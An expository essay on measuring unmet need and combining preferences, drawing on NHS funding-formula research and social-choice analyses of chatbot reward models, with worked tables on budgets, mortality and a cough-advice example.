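Users sometimes have no preference to report. Bundorf and Polyakova (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Healthcare*, point out that patients may not know how they value a treatment's possible results, and that doctors often help them work it out. A program could recommend treatments that satisfied similar patients, but this assumes that those patients chose well. It could instead follow expert advice, but then the experts' values replace the patient's. Rubrics that experts write for grading chatbot answers carry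 the same risk. They work better for matters of fact, such as whether a dose is safe, than for deciding whether a longer life is worth the side effects.

Language models may be a cheap substitute for asking people. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to choose between pairs of life stories that differed in income, lifespan and other ways. They gave the same pairs to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, and the researchers estimate that the model identified the majority preference in 86% to 92% of pairs. The human results were not yet public, so the model could not have memorized them.

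This could help a developer decide which questions to put to real people, but the study tested average preferences among American adults. People with little access to the internet have written less of the text that models learn from, so a model may have the least information about the people whose preferences are hardest to observe.

Measured outcomes, such as the illness counts that replaced cost in the care management study, don't rely on opinions, but they can still depend on access. If a chatbot advises everyone with a certain symptom to see a specialist, people who live near one will recover more often. A reward model trained on recovery might learn that the advice is bad for rural users, when the problem is distance. The developer should compare different answers given to people with similar access, ideally by assigning the answers at random.

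| Measure | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical tests, or checks such as running a chatbot's code | Problems with a verifiable answer | Few problems have such a test |
| Surveys about unmet need or satisfaction | Pain, obstacles people know about, and personal taste | People can't report what they don't know, and their hopes adapt |
| Ratings after a delay | Regret, and whether advice worked | Fewer people reply |
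| Expert standards | Technical quality that users can't judge | Experts' values may replace users' values |
| Later outcomes, such as deaths or recovery | Comparing large groups | They are slow to appear and may depend on access |

### Using a small sample to correct a large log

Direct measures are expensive and logs are cheap, so it makes sense to combine them. A developer can train a model to predict satisfaction from the log, survey a random sample of users, and calculate

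estimated satisfaction = average prediction for all users + average of (survey answer − prediction) in the sample

The second term removes the model's average error, whatever caused it. Suppose the model predicts that 50% of a million users are satisfied. It also predicts 50% for the 1,000 users in the sample, but 70% of them say they are satisfied. The corrected estimate is 70%.

The log still helps, because it shows whether the sample happened to include unusually happy users. With the survey alone, the typical error would be 1.4 percentage points. If the predictions explain half of the variation in people's answers, the error falls to 1.0 point, as if the developer had surveyed 2,000 people.

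A reward model has to compare answers, so a single correction to the average won't fix it. The developer needs to survey users about each kind of answer whose usefulness may be misrepresented by its copy rate in the log. In the earlier example, two equally useful kinds of answer had copy rates of 60% and 30%. With 200 survey replies about each kind, the typical error in the surveyed difference in usefulness is about 5 points, which is easily precise enough to show that the 30-point gap in copying is not a gap in usefulness.

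These calculations assume that everyone in the sample replies. If satisfied users are more likely to reply, the survey results will also need correcting, and a small sample in which nearly everyone replies may be more useful than a large one in which most people don't.

A sample of users also leaves out people who don't use the service. To learn about them, a developer would have to sample the whole population, as health surveys do. The developer could give some of the nonusers free access and help for a month, then ask what they found useful. They would have only a month's experience to draw on, but they wouldn't be guessing about something they had never tried.

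## When correcting for unmet need conflicts with other aims

Even with a perfect measure of need, a government would have to choose an aim before dividing its health budget. It could try to meet the same share of need everywhere, produce as much health as possible, or narrow the gap in health between rich and poor. Barr and colleagues designed their corrections for unmet need to serve only the first aim, and their simulations suggest the corrections can work against the other two.

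Suppose two areas have equal populations. Treating everyone who could benefit would cost £40 million in area A and £60 million in area B, but the government has only £60 million for both. Without care, 200 people would die each year in A and 300 in B. Each £1 million spent prevents three deaths in A or two in B.

| Aim | Budget for A | Budget for B | Deaths in A | Deaths in B | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
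| Meet the same share of need | £24 million | £36 million | 128 | 228 | 356 |
| Prevent the most deaths | £40 million | £20 million | 80 | 260 | 340 |
| Close the gap in deaths | £4 million | £56 million | 188 | 188 | 376 |

The government in this example knows exactly how much need there is, but each aim still requires a different budget. Barr and colleagues point out that funding in proportion to need gives everyone some care, while maximizing health could leave some people with none if treating others does more good. Proportional funding also treats Culyer's patients Charlie and Dawn alike, although Dawn would benefit far more. It gives no priority to people from places where residents die young.

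### How spending affects deaths

To predict how a new formula would affect health, researchers need to know how many deaths extra spending prevents. They can't simply compare areas with large and small budgets, because the NHS gives more money to sicker areas, where more people die anyway. *Do the Poor Gain More?* (Anaya-Montes, Grašič and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same research program addressed this by looking for an instrumental variable, which changes spending but affects deaths only through spending.

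Their instrument was the difference between an area's existing budget and its target under the formula. The NHS moves budgets toward their targets in small steps to avoid sudden cuts, so an area can stay above or below its target for years. In 2018/19, budgets ranged from about 5% below target to 30% above. The researchers could therefore compare areas with similar measured need but different budgets.

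Barr and colleagues report that a 1% rise in spending cut mortality by 0.83% (95% confidence interval 0.23% to 1.42%). That would be roughly 4,300 of the 513,000 deaths in England in 2018. The reduction was 0.46% in the most affluent fifth of neighborhoods, 0.64% in the most deprived fifth, and larger in the fifths between them. The preferred estimate in *Do the Poor Gain More?* is 0.92%.

The instrument predicts spending well, but no test can show that it affects deaths only through spending. It also depends on the formula that Barr and colleagues want to correct. If the formula misses a lot of illness in an area, the area's target will be too low and its budget will look generous. Its high death rate will then make generous funding look ineffective. Anaya-Montes and colleagues adjusted for the formula's measure of age-related need, local prices and six kinds of deprivation, but illness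 that none of these capture could still bias the results. They also had to assume that the differences in funding had lasted several years.

The pattern across rich and poor neighborhoods is less certain than the overall effect. The researchers fitted one model in percentages and another in pounds and deaths. The table converts both sets of estimates into deaths prevented by a 1% rise in spending, using each group's average death rate and budget.

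| Neighborhoods | Fall in mortality, percentage model | Deaths prevented per 100,000 people, percentage model | Deaths prevented per 100,000 people, pounds model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least deprived fifth | 0.88% | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Second fifth | 1.04% | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Middle fifth | 1.01% | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.94% | 10.5 | 5.8 |
| Most deprived fifth | 0.76% | 10.5 | 2.7 |

The models' estimates are nearly the same for the least deprived neighborhoods but differ almost fourfold for the most deprived. Whether the poor gain more or less than the rich therefore depends on which model is right. Anaya-Montes and colleagues write that the middle group gained significantly more than the others in 10 of 12 versions of their analysis, but their results table marks the difference as significant in only four.

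Anaya-Montes and colleagues offer plausible reasons why the middle might gain most. People in deprived areas may be less able to get extra non-emergency care when it becomes available, and they often have several illnesses and fewer resources to help them recover. In affluent areas, extra public care may partly replace care people would have bought privately. Earlier English studies concluded that the poor gain most, and one estimated that 26% of the benefit goes to the most deprived fifth and 14% to the least deprived. Anaya-Montes and colleagues think that estimate relied too heavily on who uses emergency care. They recommend assuming that each fifth gets 20% of the benefit, which seems sensible because the pattern is so uncertain.

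### Two corrections with opposite effects

Barr and colleagues used their mortality estimates to simulate two of their corrections, keeping the total budget fixed. One of these, the responsiveness adjustment, re-estimates the cost of each illness after excluding the quarter of areas where spending follows need least closely. In the simulation, it reduced deaths in the most deprived fifth of neighborhoods but increased them in every other group. Total deaths rose, and the gap between rich and poor narrowed.

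The underdiagnosis adjustment, which gives diagnosed cases more weight where doctors miss more disease, had the opposite effects. Total deaths fell, but the gap widened because deaths fell in the least deprived neighborhoods and rose in the most deprived. This simulation used the estimates of missed disease based on death records, not the survey estimates.

These results depend on who benefits from extra spending, which is uncertain, so they are weak evidence about what either correction would do in practice. But they show that two attempts to measure need better can have opposite side effects. A government might prefer the responsiveness adjustment because it narrows the gap, or the underdiagnosis adjustment because it prevents more deaths, but neither reason is evidence that the preferred adjustment measures need more accurately.

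### One adjustment for two purposes

According to the Department of Health, the English formula's main aim was originally to let local bodies buy similar services for populations with similar need, and in 1999 the government added the aim of reducing avoidable health inequalities. The NHS now addresses both unmet need and inequality with a single adjustment based on avoidable mortality. NHS England's *Review of the health inequalities adjustment to the CCG funding formulae* (2022) defines avoidable mortality as deaths before age 75 from a list of causes that prevention or treatment could have avoided.

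The adjustment sets aside part of the budget for areas with the highest avoidable mortality. Barr and colleagues put the share at 10–15%. NHS England gives it as 10% for core services, 15% for primary care and 5% for specialized services. The NHS England (2025) guide to the 2026/27 formulas still includes the adjustment, under the heading "Unmet need and health inequalities adjustment".

When one adjustment serves both purposes, nobody can tell whether it is the right size for either. Some of Barr and colleagues' corrections suggest that unmet need is greatest among older people in affluent areas. If new data show the same, more of the money should go to those areas if it is meant for unmet need, but it should stay in deprived areas, where more people die young, if it is meant to reduce inequality. Officials also can't tell whether to shrink the adjustment once the main formula captures unmet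 need better, because they have never decided how much of it was for unmet need.

Barr and colleagues found no consistent association between their estimates of unmet need and avoidable mortality. They recommend correcting for unmet need within the formula and keeping a separate adjustment for inequality. This would at least make the trade-off visible, so the NHS could debate how much to spend on reducing inequality without treating that as a technical question about need.

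A separate adjustment would still be imprecise. Most health inequality in England is between neighborhoods within the same funding area, and the NHS can't be sure that extra money for an area will reach its poorest residents. Anaya-Montes and colleagues argue that narrowing the gap also requires better targeting within areas and more spending outside hospitals.

### Combining users who disagree

A developer who has corrected for missing users faces a similar choice about how to combine preferences, because the users may want different things. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a reward model trained on pooled judgments from an unrepresentative group of contractors combines their preferences by an implicit rule, which is not the same as following society's preferences. Recruiting a representative group would correct the sample, but the model would still combine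 preferences by that implicit rule.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, standard training ranks each answer by how often it beats a randomly chosen alternative. This is a version of a voting method called the Borda count. It tends to favor answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate.

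Suppose a chatbot has three possible answers to a question about a persistent cough. The first tells the user to see a specialist, the second also explains how to book a video appointment, and the third mostly covers remote care. A quarter of users live far from any specialist. The table shows how much each group benefits from each answer and how often each answer would win under the Boltzmann model with β = 1.

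| Answer | Benefit to users near a specialist (75%) | Benefit to users far from one (25%) | Average benefit | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See a specialist | 8 | 0 | 6.0 | 61% |
| Specialist or video appointment | 7 | 5 | 6.5 | 53% |
| Care from a distance | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 36% |

A standard reward model would choose the first answer, a rule that maximizes average benefit would choose the second, and a rule that helps the worst-off group as much as possible would choose the third.

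Correcting for missing users does not resolve this disagreement. If distant users made up only a tenth of the original log, the first answer would have the highest average benefit, at 7.2 compared with 6.8 for the second. Restoring their share to a quarter makes the second answer best on average, but the first still wins the most comparisons because each choice counts once, whether the person barely prefers an answer or depends on it.

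### Objections to each rule

Counting wins requires only ordinary comparison data, but the result depends on which alternatives the developer includes. Suppose an answer beats one rival 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. If the data contain nine paraphrases of the weaker rival and one copy of the stronger, the answer wins 58% of its comparisons. If the proportions are reversed, it wins 42%. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to near-duplicates, though the developer must decide how similar two answers have to be to count as near-duplicates. They also describe a proof that a reward model with limited flexibility can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the other.

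Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, trains the chatbot so that no other chatbot would beat it in more than half of comparisons. It doesn't need a single score for each answer. It helps when majority preferences go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, because the chatbot can vary its answers.

Nash learning also has a better worst-case guarantee. Researchers measure the loss from a rule by dividing the highest possible average benefit by the average benefit the rule achieves. If benefits range from 0 to 1 and β is large, the worst-case ratio is at least about β with standard reward modeling, but only about β/2 with Nash learning. No method that uses one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee a ratio below about β/2.

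These are mathematical limits for the least favorable populations, not measurements of real chatbots. A better guarantee also doesn't always lead to a better choice. In the cough example, Nash learning would still choose the first answer because it beats the second 55% of the time and the third 66% of the time.

The best-known argument for maximizing average benefit is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. As *The Sign Estimator* (2025) explains, society must rank outcomes by the sum of people's benefits if individuals and society both choose consistently under uncertainty, society treats everyone symmetrically, and society is indifferent whenever all individuals are. Critics object that small gains for many people can then justify a large loss for a few. The rule also requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences, which gives users a reason to exaggerate theirs.

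*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove the incentive to lie about one's preferences. Its main example is random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one randomly chosen participant. Nobody gains by lying under this rule, but the other participants have to live with that person's choice.

A rule that puts the worst-off first protects the minority, but sometimes the majority loses much more than the minority gains. In the cough example, moving from the second answer to the third gives distant users one extra point and takes one point from three times as many people. The rule can also depend heavily on small groups with few records, whose benefits are the hardest to estimate. A compromise called Nash welfare, which is unrelated to Nash learning, multiplies people's benefits together. The first answer gives some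 users nothing, so its product is zero, and Nash welfare would choose the second.

Rules that protect minorities need more information than most comparison data contain. If each person makes one choice and the total splits evenly, everyone may be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer one answer and half the other. Repeating the question can help distinguish these cases, as in the kidney study. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the mix of preferences in a population. The developer must also record which choices came from the same person. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that even finding the single chatbot with the highest average benefit may require knowing who gave each judgment or what type of user they were, which developers often don't know.

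The choice of rule can also affect whose opinions a developer pays to collect. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proposes dividing limited human feedback among kinds of users according to a welfare measure of how well the training data represent each kind. It gives a mathematical guarantee about how the method divides the feedback and experimental evidence about the resulting chatbots. A developer who cares most about the worst-represented group would presumably spend more on that group's feedback than one who maximizes the average.

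### One model or several

If users want different things for good reasons, a developer may not need to choose one answer for all of them. In the cough example, a chatbot that knew where users lived could give the first answer to people near a specialist and the third to everyone else. The average benefit would be 7.5, higher than with any single answer.

Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to do this. Developers can train a separate reward model for each group of users, or combine a few shared models in different proportions for each person. They can also show several answers at once, or choose among the models at random so that minority views sometimes appear.

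Personalization can narrow the range of information people see and reinforce what they already believe. It also requires enough data about each person, so it may work worst for people who have left few records. A personalized model can treat a lack of access as a personal preference. If the woman with no clinic nearby always asks about pharmacies, the model may stop mentioning clinics to her, even after one opens.
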